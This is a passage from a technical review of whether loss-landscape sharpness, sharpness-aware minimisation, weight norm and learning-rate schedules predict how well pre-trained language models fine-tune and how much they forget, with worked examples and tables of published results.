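The derivation has a gap because it assumes that the features are exactly uncorrelated in the training data. Under that assumption, only one set of coefficients could fit perfectly, leaving no alternatives to choose between. The L1 result still holds without the assumption, because the trace depends only on the scale of each feature, but the worst-case result then holds only approximately.

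Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 of these networks with 200 features, 90% of them irrelevant, using various learning rates and random starting weights. The average-case measure that matches the L1 norm had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, better than the ordinary trace. It still put about one pair of networks in ten in the wrong order, even though the researchers chose this type of network because its generalisation is well understood. The average-case and worst-case versions could rank the networks in opposite orders.

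### Lowering sharpness on purpose

A correlation between sharpness and test error cannot show what would happen if a developer changed sharpness and kept the other settings the same. Ordinary sharpness cannot directly cause test error, because rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing test error. Training for low sharpness could still reduce test error if it leads the model to learn a different function.

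Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this in two steps. With g the gradient of the loss at the current weights w, Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022), in *Train Flat, Then Compress*, give the update in essentially this form:

1. Find a nearby point with a higher loss by moving a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to w and apply it there: w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖).

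Suppose the two-weight network is at (0.8, 0.6), with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.1. The product of the weights is 0.48, short of the target of 1, and the gradient is (−0.312, −0.416). The first step moves the weights uphill to (0.74, 0.52), which raises the loss from 0.135 to 0.189. The gradient there is (−0.320, −0.455). Using that gradient to update the original weights gives (0.832, 0.646), whereas plain gradient descent would give (0.831, 0.642).

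SAM has raised the smaller weight slightly more. Near a minimum of this network, each small SAM step shrinks a² − b² by a fraction of about 2ηρ², whereas very small plain gradient steps preserve it. SAM would slowly move the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), and the Hessian trace would fall from 100 towards 2. The network would compute the same function throughout, so SAM would greatly reduce sharpness without improving the predictions.

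A real network can fit the training data with many different functions, and SAM can change which one training finds. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2022) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* that SAM improved language models on several language-understanding and question-answering benchmarks, with especially large gains when training data were limited.

Na and colleagues found much smaller gains for BERT-Base, with ρ = 0.05 and three random seeds per method. The scores are percentages or correlations multiplied by 100:

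| Task | Adam | SAM with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| QNLI (question answering as inference) | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 88.5 | 89.2 |

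The average gain is 0.2 points. On MRPC and CoLA, the gain is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. RTE has the smallest training set of the nine, so its lower score does not fit the pattern of larger gains with less data, although its scores also vary considerably between seeds. SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a variant that needs less computation on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and on a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

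SAM's advantage was larger when Na and colleagues compressed the networks by pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. They pruned in stages and, after each stage, reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned again. The average gain from SAM was 1.3 points with these resets and 0.3 without them. This suggests that SAM helped mainly by identifying a better set of weights to keep, rather than by making the finished network more tolerant of pruning.

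Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training, also leads to flatter minima. Na and colleagues found that, with the resets, it beat Adam on all eight tasks they tried it on. SAM and weight averaging are very different methods, so the fact that both help is some evidence that flatness itself helps, though both change more than flatness. SAM can also help when used in pre-training, where Watts and colleagues found that it reduced later forgetting.

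Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma argued in 2023 that lower sharpness cannot be the whole explanation for SAM's success. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, they studied two-layer networks and found three different situations, depending on the architecture and the data:

| Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Do methods that minimise sharpness generalise? |
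|---|---|
| Yes | Yes |
| No | No |
| No | Yes |

The last row matters most for SAM because some of the flattest possible networks there generalise badly, yet training for low sharpness still finds one that generalises well. Since flatness does not distinguish this network from the ones that generalise badly, something else about the training path must lead to it.

One possible explanation is that SAM computes sharpness on a small subset of the training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier work that stresses how much SAM's success depends on this. SAM then penalises weights for which a small change would greatly increase the loss on a few particular examples, even if the average loss over the whole training set would barely move. Sharpness measured on the full training set can miss this sensitivity, so it may fail to rank fine-tuned networks even where SAM improves them.

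## Does a flatter or smaller-norm pre-trained checkpoint fine-tune better?

There is some evidence that flatter language-model checkpoints do better after fine-tuning, but it comes from small sets of checkpoints that differed in training settings as well as sharpness. There is no comparable evidence for weight norm.

### Equal pre-training loss, unequal checkpoints

Developers usually compare checkpoints by pre-training loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that this can miss large differences. They trained language models to fill in a hidden token in a sentence, and obtained models with nearly equal loss in three ways:

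- They continued training after the loss had stopped falling.
- They made the network larger than it needed to be to reach the lowest possible loss.
- They used an adversarial algorithm, which lowered the pre-training loss as usual but also altered the network to make it worse at a chosen later task.

They generated the text themselves so that they would know the lowest possible loss. The first dataset came from a random grammar that builds sentences as trees, and the downstream task was to identify the grammatical symbol that generated a given span of words. The second came from a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends on an unseen state, and the task was to identify that state. They generated the third with OPT-125M, a small language model, using only 2,000 different tokens. On the grammar data, the lowest possible loss is 3.196, and a transformer with 235 million parameters reached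 3.204.

Flatter networks did better in each comparison. The sharpness measure is the Hessian trace of the pre-training loss:

| Change | Hessian trace | Accuracy on the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial instead of normal training, grammar data | 8.0 to 19.3 | 55.7% to 50.2% |
| Larger networks, grammar data | 19.8 to 12.6 | 40.4% to 50.5% |
| Longer training, grammar data | fell | rose by 1.6 points |
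| Longer training, hidden Markov data | fell | rose by 4.0 points |

The first two comparisons have other explanations. The adversarial algorithm was designed to lower accuracy on the later task. It trained a classifier on that task and changed the network to make the classifier fail, so the extra sharpness may be a side effect. Model size may explain the second comparison, as it explained most of the correlation among the nine language models that O'Neill and colleagues tested. The cleanest comparison, longer training of one network, gave the smallest gains.

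Much of this evidence also comes from linear probes, which freeze the checkpoint's weights. A flat minimum therefore cannot help these probes by limiting how much the loss rises when the weights move. In these experiments, low sharpness seems to indicate better features.

Liu and colleagues also explain why longer training might flatten a network. Language is unpredictable, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero, and random batches keep moving the weights after the average loss has stopped falling, with larger movements in directions of high curvature. If the minima form a smooth connected surface, plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate drifts along it towards a lower Hessian trace. The drift per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, so at a fixed batch size, a learning rate ten times smaller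 makes the drift per step a hundred times smaller.

### A theorem about brackets

Liu and colleagues prove a link between flatness and later performance for a very simple language, whose sentences contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Pre-training hides one bracket, and a network can recover it by counting the others. For example, "(())(_" has three opening brackets and two closing ones, so the hidden one must be a closing bracket. The later task is to compute the difference between the two counts in random strings, which need not balance.

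Two neurons are enough for both tasks, one for a surplus of opening brackets and one for a surplus of closing brackets. A network can also solve the pre-training task with many random neurons whose contributions happen to add up to the right answer, but those neurons are unrelated to the later task. They also make the network sharper, because their contributions partly cancel. For example, an output of 1 can come from one neuron that contributes 1, or from two that contribute 5 and −4. Raising the first neuron's contribution by 10% changes the output by 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

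The theorem concerns one-layer transformers with zero pre-training loss. If we take the flattest of these and fit a new output layer to n labelled strings, the resulting model makes no errors on the later task with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is 99.9% for ten strings. The theorem covers only the flattest network, so it does not show that the flatter of two ordinary checkpoints fine-tunes better.

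These conditions differ greatly from ordinary pre-training. The synthetic sentences have at most 32 tokens, and for two of the three datasets the later tasks use text from the same source as pre-training. Liu and colleagues compare networks at almost the lowest possible loss, which they thought would take too much compute to reach on real large-scale data. Real checkpoints usually differ in loss, and the flatter one may have the higher loss.

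### Pre-training without learning-rate decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of this kind in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training because this reduces the loss. Yano and colleagues pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under seven schedules. One kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, and the other six lowered it to a tenth of its peak or to zero.

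They fine-tuned every model on a public collection of instructions and averaged its scores on three benchmarks: AlpacaEval (following instructions, with another language model as the judge), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). In some experiments they inserted mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, and averaged seven benchmarks. The table compares the constant schedule with the best decayed schedule in each column:

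| Experiment | Extra validation loss before fine-tuning | Gain after fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | 0.071 | 0.3 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | 0.127 | 1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | 0.062 | 0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | 0.102 | 1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 0.055 | 1.4 |

The constant schedule had a higher loss and a better final score in all six comparisons. Scoring best six times out of six against several other schedules would be very unlikely if the schedule made no difference. The size of each gain is less certain, because there was only one pre-training run per schedule. At 1B, two schedules that differed only in whether the learning rate fell to a tenth or to zero scored 54.1 and 53.1, a larger difference than the 0.3-point gain. Yano and colleagues also chose each model's fine-tuning learning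 rate by its AlpacaEval score, which then counted towards the reported average.

The gains were uneven across benchmarks. Without mid-training, the constant schedule did better than the best decayed one on TruthfulQA, by 1.5 points at 1B and 1.9 at 8B, but slightly worse on MMLU. With mid-training at 8B, the whole 1.1-point gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other six benchmarks, the constant-rate model and the best decayed one both averaged about 43%. The constant-rate model was already ahead on GSM8K before fine-tuning, by 52.8% to 42.4%, so this gain does not show that it adapted better.

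Another pair of 8B models gives stronger evidence of an effect on adaptation. Both were pre-trained at a constant learning rate, but only one had its rate decayed in mid-training. Before fine-tuning, the decayed model scored slightly higher on GSM8K, 53.9% against 52.8%. After both were fine-tuned at the same learning rate, it scored 34.5% and the other model 54.7%. On AlpacaEval, however, the decayed model scored higher, 68.6% against 64.1%.

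An older result for images supports the same conclusion. Neyshabur and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout one ImageNet run and fine-tuned a network from each. Pre-training accuracy stalled before the learning rate fell at epochs 30 and 60, then jumped. For photographs and clip art, fine-tuned accuracy had already improved significantly at checkpoints 29 and 59, just before the jumps. They concluded that pre-training performance is not always a reliable guide to how useful a checkpoint is.

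### Does flatness explain the gain?

Yano and colleagues attribute the better scores to flatness. They estimated the Hessian trace of the 1B models throughout pre-training, using held-out examples of both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. On both, the trace was about two to three times higher with learning-rate decay than with the constant schedule. This agrees with other work that Rofin and colleagues review, although they note that nobody has definitively proved that language models follow the edge-of-stability pattern.

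Across the seven 1B schedules, the trace had a correlation of −0.709 with the score after fine-tuning. If the models are treated as independent points, the 95% interval runs from −0.95 to 0.09. Higher validation loss also went with a better final score in these models, with a correlation of about 0.67, but that is not good evidence that a high loss makes a model easier to fine-tune. The constant schedule produced both the highest loss and the best score, and it has a large influence on a correlation among so few models. It could influence the correlation with sharpness just as much.

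The gain could have other explanations. Fine-tuning ended with the learning rate falling to zero, so the constant-rate checkpoint may have benefited from a decay that the others had already been through. Yano and colleagues also do not report an adaptive version of the trace, so part of the difference could come from the size of the weights.

If flatter checkpoints tolerate larger steps, they should do best at higher fine-tuning learning rates. The constant-rate 1B model did best at 0.0003 and all six decayed models at 0.0001, which is consistent with this explanation. But after mid-training, the constant-rate 8B model did best at 0.000001, while most of the decayed models did best at rates 10 to 100 times higher.

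Watts and colleagues ran a better test, which changed sharpness but kept the schedule the same. They pre-trained small language models with SAM and with ordinary AdamW. Even when they used SAM only while the learning rate was decaying, the checkpoint reached a lower loss on programming data than the AdamW one for the same amount of forgetting. They also found that decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pre-training loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

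This is stronger evidence that sharpness itself matters, since the learning rate cannot explain the result with SAM. But SAM may change more than sharpness, and a better trade-off does not guarantee a better score on the new task, which may be all a developer cares about. Yano and colleagues therefore show that avoiding decay can help, but they do not show that low sharpness causes the gain, only that it accompanies it.

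### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Weight decay changes the weight norm directly, so it seems a natural way to test whether smaller-norm checkpoints fine-tune better. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied it in pre-training and measured plasticity, meaning how well a model performs on a new task after fine-tuning on it. They used two model families and two lengths of pre-training, and fine-tuned the checkpoints on twelve tasks. The table gives the best decay strengths for pre-training loss and for the average over six reasoning tasks:

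| Model | Training tokens per weight | Checkpoints fine-tuned | Best for pre-training loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 20 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 140 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The usual weight decay is 0.1, and in all five groups a stronger decay than this gave better results after fine-tuning. In the last group, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 or 1.0 increased the pre-training loss from 2.609 to 2.621 or 2.706, yet both of the higher-decay checkpoints did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also tried 1.5, 3 and 10 on the two smaller Llama models, but both models did best at 1.0, and a decay of 10 badly damaged pre-training.

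Han and colleagues measured the weight norm only for the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Stronger weight decay reduced the norm, except in the input layer, which OLMo-2 training exempts from decay. They did not test whether the norm predicts performance after fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues examined three other effects of weight decay. With stronger decay, linear probes could read the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's internal representations. The combined query and key matrices of the attention layers had a lower effective rank, which roughly halved at a decay of 1.0. The gap between training and validation loss also shrank. They call these explanations correlational because all three changed together. The evidence about the norm is also correlational, since the experiment shows that weight decay affects fine-tuning but not that it does so by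 making the weights smaller.

A smaller norm could matter by making fine-tuning steps larger relative to the weights. If a layer's output goes straight into normalisation, only the direction of its weights affects the result. A step of length 1 at right angles to weights of norm 100 turns them by 0.57 degrees, while the same step turns weights of norm 50 by 1.15 degrees. Halving the norm then has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A smaller-norm checkpoint could therefore look more adaptable only because the chosen learning rate was too low for the others.

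Han and colleagues partly ruled this out. They fine-tuned four OLMo-2 checkpoints on two of the reasoning datasets, using three learning rates that spanned a sixfold range and varying the batch size and fine-tuning weight decay. Checkpoints pre-trained with stronger weight decay still did better, both on average and when each checkpoint had its own best settings.

For such a layer, a smaller norm also means greater sharpness by the ordinary measures. Halving its weights quadruples the curvature with respect to them. A developer may therefore be unable to find a checkpoint with both low ordinary sharpness and a small norm.

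### No direct test of checkpoint norms

No published study seems to have ranked a set of checkpoints by weight norm or path norm and compared the ranking with their results after fine-tuning. The lack of path-norm studies is partly because the standard calculation does not apply to attention layers. Weight norm takes seconds to compute, and suitable checkpoints exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied vision transformers from 28 pre-training recipes with different weight decay, but measured sharpness only after fine-tuning.

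The nearest evidence concerns how accurate a model already is, rather than how well it fine-tunes. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) compared several weight norms with the reported test accuracy of hundreds of public pre-trained models. The norms correlated well with accuracy among well-trained models, but often failed to separate well-trained from poorly trained ones. Measures based on the distribution of each weight matrix's eigenvalues did better.

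*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained a predictor on simple statistics of the weights, using a collection of 120,000 small image networks. The predictor ranked networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98, where 1 would be perfect, so the weights contain a lot of information about a network's current accuracy. But the predictor learned from thousands of examples how to combine many statistics, whereas a single norm is just one statistic, used without any such training.

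Neither result shows how a checkpoint will respond to further training, since Yano and colleagues and Han and colleagues both found that a checkpoint that is better before fine-tuning can be worse afterwards. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) examines whether a measure of a checkpoint predicts learning on a new task, but the existing measures it considers are ranks of the network's features and gradients, not norms.

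### Few independent checkpoints

All these studies have far fewer checkpoints than fine-tuning runs. In their check on learning rates, Han and colleagues fine-tuned 216 models from only four checkpoints. More fine-tuning runs give a more precise score for each checkpoint, but they don't increase the number of checkpoints to rank. Successive checkpoints from one run, which Liu and colleagues used to study longer training, are not independent, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate across them.

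With only three checkpoints, as in the Llama-2 4B group, a random ordering would be completely right one time in six. In larger groups, Han and colleagues found that leaving out a single checkpoint could noticeably change the size of the correlation between pre-training loss and reasoning accuracy, and even reverse its sign. If Yano and colleagues had found their correlation of −0.709 among 30 independent checkpoints instead of seven, the 95% interval would have run from −0.85 to −0.47.

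Collections of that size are feasible for smaller models. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, completed nearly 600 pre-training runs with models of 30 to 600 million weights. Checkpoints from the Muon optimiser had a lower pre-training loss than those from AdamW, but with enough pre-training data the AdamW checkpoints gave a better balance of learning and forgetting. They explain the reversal with a measure computed from the model's outputs, not with sharpness or weight norm. With a collection like theirs, researchers could test whether flatter or smaller-norm checkpoints still do better than others with the same optimiser, size and amount of data.

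## Do sharpness and distance predict what a model forgets?

Sharpness and distance are more directly connected to forgetting than to accuracy on a new task. If forgetting means a rise in the pre-training loss, it depends on how sharply that loss curves around the checkpoint and how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Experiments with small language models largely support this. However, an estimate based on curvature and distance can be far off when the weights move a long way, and distance alone is a weak predictor.

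### The quadratic estimate

Let L be the loss on pre-training data, w⁰ the checkpoint, and d the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Near the checkpoint,

L(w⁰ + d) − L(w⁰) ≈ g · d + ½ dᵀHd,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of L at w⁰. Watts and colleagues drop the first term, because long pre-training usually leaves the gradient small. The directional sharpness along d is κ = dᵀHd / ‖d‖², so

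rise in pre-training loss ≈ ½ × ‖d‖² × κ.

With a distance of 0.2 and a curvature of 10, the estimated rise is 0.2. Halving the curvature lowers it to 0.1. Halving the distance instead lowers it to 0.05, because the distance is squared. Only the curvature along d matters, so a checkpoint with a large λmax may forget little if fine-tuning avoids the directions of highest curvature.

The gradient term can matter if pre-training stopped early or the new data resemble the old. If the pre-training loss has a slope of plus or minus 0.5 along d, moving 0.2 in that direction changes the loss by another 0.1 up or down, which is half of the estimate above.

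The estimate also assumes that the weights move only a small distance, and it can be too high or too low when they move further. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), the estimated rise is 0.5 whether both weights increase by 0.5 or both decrease by 0.5. The actual rise is 0.78 for the increase and 0.28 for the decrease.

The estimate depends on d, which can be computed only after fine-tuning. By then, anyone with a sample of the pre-training data can measure the rise in loss directly. The estimate is therefore more useful for explaining forgetting and deciding how to pre-train than for testing a finished model.

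### Longer pre-training and greater sensitivity

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, on Anthropic-HH, a collection of instructions and preferred responses. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the new task. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily with more pre-training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks such as ARC, a set of school science questions. Its performance after fine-tuning was about the same as that of the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

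This effect, called catastrophic overtraining, is a small one seen in one pre-training run. It did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, more pre-training kept improving the new skill, but the model also forgot more.

In the controlled experiment, the group pre-trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, ending every run at a learning rate of zero. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and found that it did more damage to models with more pre-training, which they call progressive sensitivity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

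The distance travelled in these runs was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate and did not depend on the length of pre-training. At a given learning rate, checkpoints with more pre-training forgot more even though their weights moved about equally far, so distance could not have been used to rank these checkpoints by forgetting. It was more informative about runs from a single checkpoint, where higher learning rates increased both distance and forgetting.

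Longer pre-training becomes harmful when the model's sensitivity to fine-tuning grows faster than the model improves. Suppose three successive checkpoints have pre-training losses of 3.00, 2.90 and 2.85, and fine-tuning raises these by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The losses after fine-tuning are 3.05, 3.00 and 3.05, so the second checkpoint is the best starting point even though the third has the lowest loss before fine-tuning.

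A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can compensate for the extra sensitivity, but it may also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for performance on each new task. Even then, beyond some point, more pre-training raised the loss on pre-training data after fine-tuning for four of the six tasks they highlight, and raised the loss on the new task for two.

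They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pre-training loss by σ². It also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds 2Dγ²σ to the loss, where D is the network's width and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. If 2Dγ² = 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss under noise by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Since the network learns weaker features later, longer pre-training eventually makes it perform worse under noise.

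The argument for fine-tuning is similar. A feature the network has not learned stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot damage it. A learned feature moves from its old strength to the strength the new task requires. If the new strength is more than double the old one, the damage exceeds the benefit of having learned the feature. Penalising the change delays this point but worsens performance on the new task.

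### Flattening the checkpoint on purpose

If curvature causes the extra forgetting, a flatter checkpoint should forget less. Watts and colleagues tested this with more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They pre-trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either AdamW or SAM. They chose the learning rates to suit AdamW and reused them for SAM, which gave AdamW an advantage.

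They fine-tuned the checkpoints on five datasets at many learning rates. At matched fine-tuning loss, the clearest result came from the 60-million-weight model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on StarCoder, a code dataset, raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 for the AdamW checkpoint and by 0.1 for the SAM checkpoint. Under the quadratic estimate, making the increase five times smaller requires dividing the directional sharpness by five or the distance by about 2.2.

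The gains were smallest for Tülu-3, an instruction dataset, perhaps because its text is closest to the pre-training data. SAM checkpoints forgot less than others with the same pre-training loss. The group made this comparison because SAM often gave a slightly higher pre-training loss, so it might have helped only by slowing training, much like stopping early. SAM checkpoints also kept their advantage when fine-tuning included a penalty, weighted by Fisher information, for moving weights from their old values. SAM therefore seems to have a benefit that restraining the weights during fine-tuning can't provide.

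SAM's advantage grew as pre-training increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens, because the AdamW checkpoints became more fragile. The learning rate may also have contributed to this fragility. Watts and colleagues lowered the peak pre-training rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 over the same range to get the best pre-training loss, and their own experiments show that lower peak rates increase forgetting. SAM and AdamW used the same rate at each token budget, so this does not undermine the comparison between them.

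They also tried SAM at a larger scale. Starting from OLMo-2-1B, which its developers had pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, they continued training on 50 billion more with either optimiser. The two resulting models had nearly equal averages on ten benchmarks, 43.2 for AdamW and 42.9 for SAM. At matched fine-tuning loss, the SAM model's benchmark average fell less:

| Later change | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
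|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 40% |

The fourth fine-tuning dataset was MusicPile, a collection of texts about music. Watts and colleagues write in their results that the SAM model was more robust on all four datasets, but in their conclusion they write that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. They give percentages only for the other three, so it is safer to count three successes. A failure on MusicPile would be surprising, because it was among the datasets with the largest gains in the smaller models.

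The result for rounding depends heavily on GSM8K, where rounding lowered the AdamW model's score from 44.0% to 21.6% and the SAM model's from 42.5% to 35.2%. Without GSM8K, SAM's advantage shrinks from 40% to about 17%. Each optimiser had only one 50-billion-token run, so the exact percentages could change if the runs were repeated.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Watts and colleagues checked the quadratic estimate on the 60-million-weight models, using the change in weights from each StarCoder run. It usually overestimated the pre-training loss after fine-tuning, and it was least accurate in the conditions that cause the most forgetting. It was close to the true value at low fine-tuning rates but much too high at high ones. It was also less accurate after longer pre-training, and for AdamW than for SAM.

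It still predicted which checkpoints would forget more. Directional sharpness along the fine-tuning path was lower for SAM at every token budget and grew more slowly as the budget increased. Higher peak learning rates in pre-training lowered both directional sharpness and forgetting.

Springer and colleagues found the opposite error in models with 30 million weights, fine-tuned to classify news articles by topic. For large movements along the straight line from a checkpoint to its fine-tuned version, the true pre-training loss was substantially higher than the quadratic estimate. They concluded that rising sharpness is not enough to explain why longer pre-training makes models more sensitive.

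The two experiments used different models, pre-training data and tasks, so it is unclear which difference reversed the error. Watts and colleagues describe the estimate as a rough upper bound, but it was too low in the other experiment. A developer who needs to keep forgetting below a limit should measure the loss directly.

Another difficulty is that κ depends on both the checkpoint and the fine-tuning run. SAM could lower it by flattening the loss in most directions or by changing the direction of fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues also added random noise in proportion to the size of each layer, and the SAM checkpoints again lost less. This favours general flattening, because random noise does not depend on the fine-tuning task.

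They attribute SAM's benefit to lower curvature rather than a shorter distance travelled. This is plausible if SAM and AdamW checkpoints travel about equally far when fine-tuned at the same learning rate. The earlier finding that distance hardly depends on pre-training length suggests they might, but it comes only from models trained with AdamW.

### Learning rates in pre-training and fine-tuning

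Progressive sensitivity could come from seeing more tokens or from lowering the learning rate near the end of pre-training. Rofin and colleagues studied two language models whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of pre-training, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion. By their noise-based estimate, sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. They then fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, and forgetting also jumped at the point in pre-training when the rate fell.

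This suggests that learning-rate decay, and not just the number of tokens, makes models forget more. It fits Yano and colleagues' finding that checkpoints without decay are flatter. But Rofin and colleagues say that their own evidence is correlational, and developers often change the training data while the learning rate decays. For example, Kalra and colleagues note that OLMo-2's training switched to a curated mixture for its final stage, while the learning rate fell to zero.

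The final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation either. Springer and colleagues decayed the rate to zero for all the small models they pre-trained, yet the models trained on more tokens were more sensitive. A longer run with the same schedule shape also spends more steps at low rates, so this experiment does not fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of decay.

In fine-tuning, a low learning rate has the opposite effect. When Rofin and colleagues compared runs on Anthropic-HH at equal training loss, higher rates rotated the models' internal features more and lowered their scores on six tests of general ability. To measure the rotation, they found the main directions in which a layer's signals vary, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the angles between the two sets. The average is zero if the directions have not changed.

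They argue that the size of the update cannot easily explain this difference, because the runs reached the same training loss. But runs with the same loss can end at different distances from the checkpoint. A run with a high learning rate may take a less direct route and end up further away, so distance could still account for part of the extra forgetting. Their measurements of rotation do not settle this, because weights can move a long way without rotating the features much, and a small move can rotate them a lot.

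Rofin and colleagues deliberately used training loss and did not test the fine-tuned models on new examples of the task, so they cannot say which learning rate best balances learning and forgetting. They recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that does not reduce performance on the new task.

### Distance in weights and change in outputs

The quadratic estimate suggests that distance should be weighted by curvature. Another approach is to measure how much fine-tuning changes the model's outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, it forgot much less with reinforcement learning, even at equal accuracy on the new task.

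To explain the difference, they ran a much smaller experiment. They pre-trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to distinguish even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the new task in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

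They then tested how well different quantities accounted for forgetting across both kinds of training. The score is R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains:

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from original to fine-tuned outputs | 0.96 |
| The same divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
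| Euclidean distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the output changes only on inputs from the new task, so computing the best predictor required no clothing images. They found runs in which the weights moved far but the model forgot little, and others in which a small movement came with a lot of forgetting. The table doesn't include the ordinary distance travelled (the square root of the sum of squared changes), but the results for the other weight measures give no reason to expect it to predict forgetting much better.

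The Fisher-weighted change is the closest of these to the quadratic estimate, because it gives more weight to changes that affect the network's predictions on the old task. It did better than the sum of absolute changes but no better than the spectral norm, which doesn't use curvature. One possible reason is that such weightings usually treat each weight separately, whereas the Hessian also includes interactions between weights. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), raising both weights by 0.1 gives a quadratic estimate of 0.02, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 0. A measure that treats the weights separately gives 0.01 in both cases.

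An additional experiment shows that the link between output change and forgetting is more than a correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would solve the new task perfectly while diverging least from the original outputs. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.3 to odd digits. Any even label is correct, so the closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", raising them to 0.71 and 0.29. Labelling every even digit "0" would be equally correct but would change the outputs far more. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from the closest distributions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

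The divergence explained less of the variation in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, and the comparison with weight measures covers only the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues cannot explain why a change in outputs on the new task should damage other abilities, and they do not know whether the relation holds in the largest models. It is unlikely to hold for every kind of weight change, because random noise added to the weights could damage old abilities while hardly affecting outputs on the new task, whereas fine-tuning mostly changes weights that affect those outputs.

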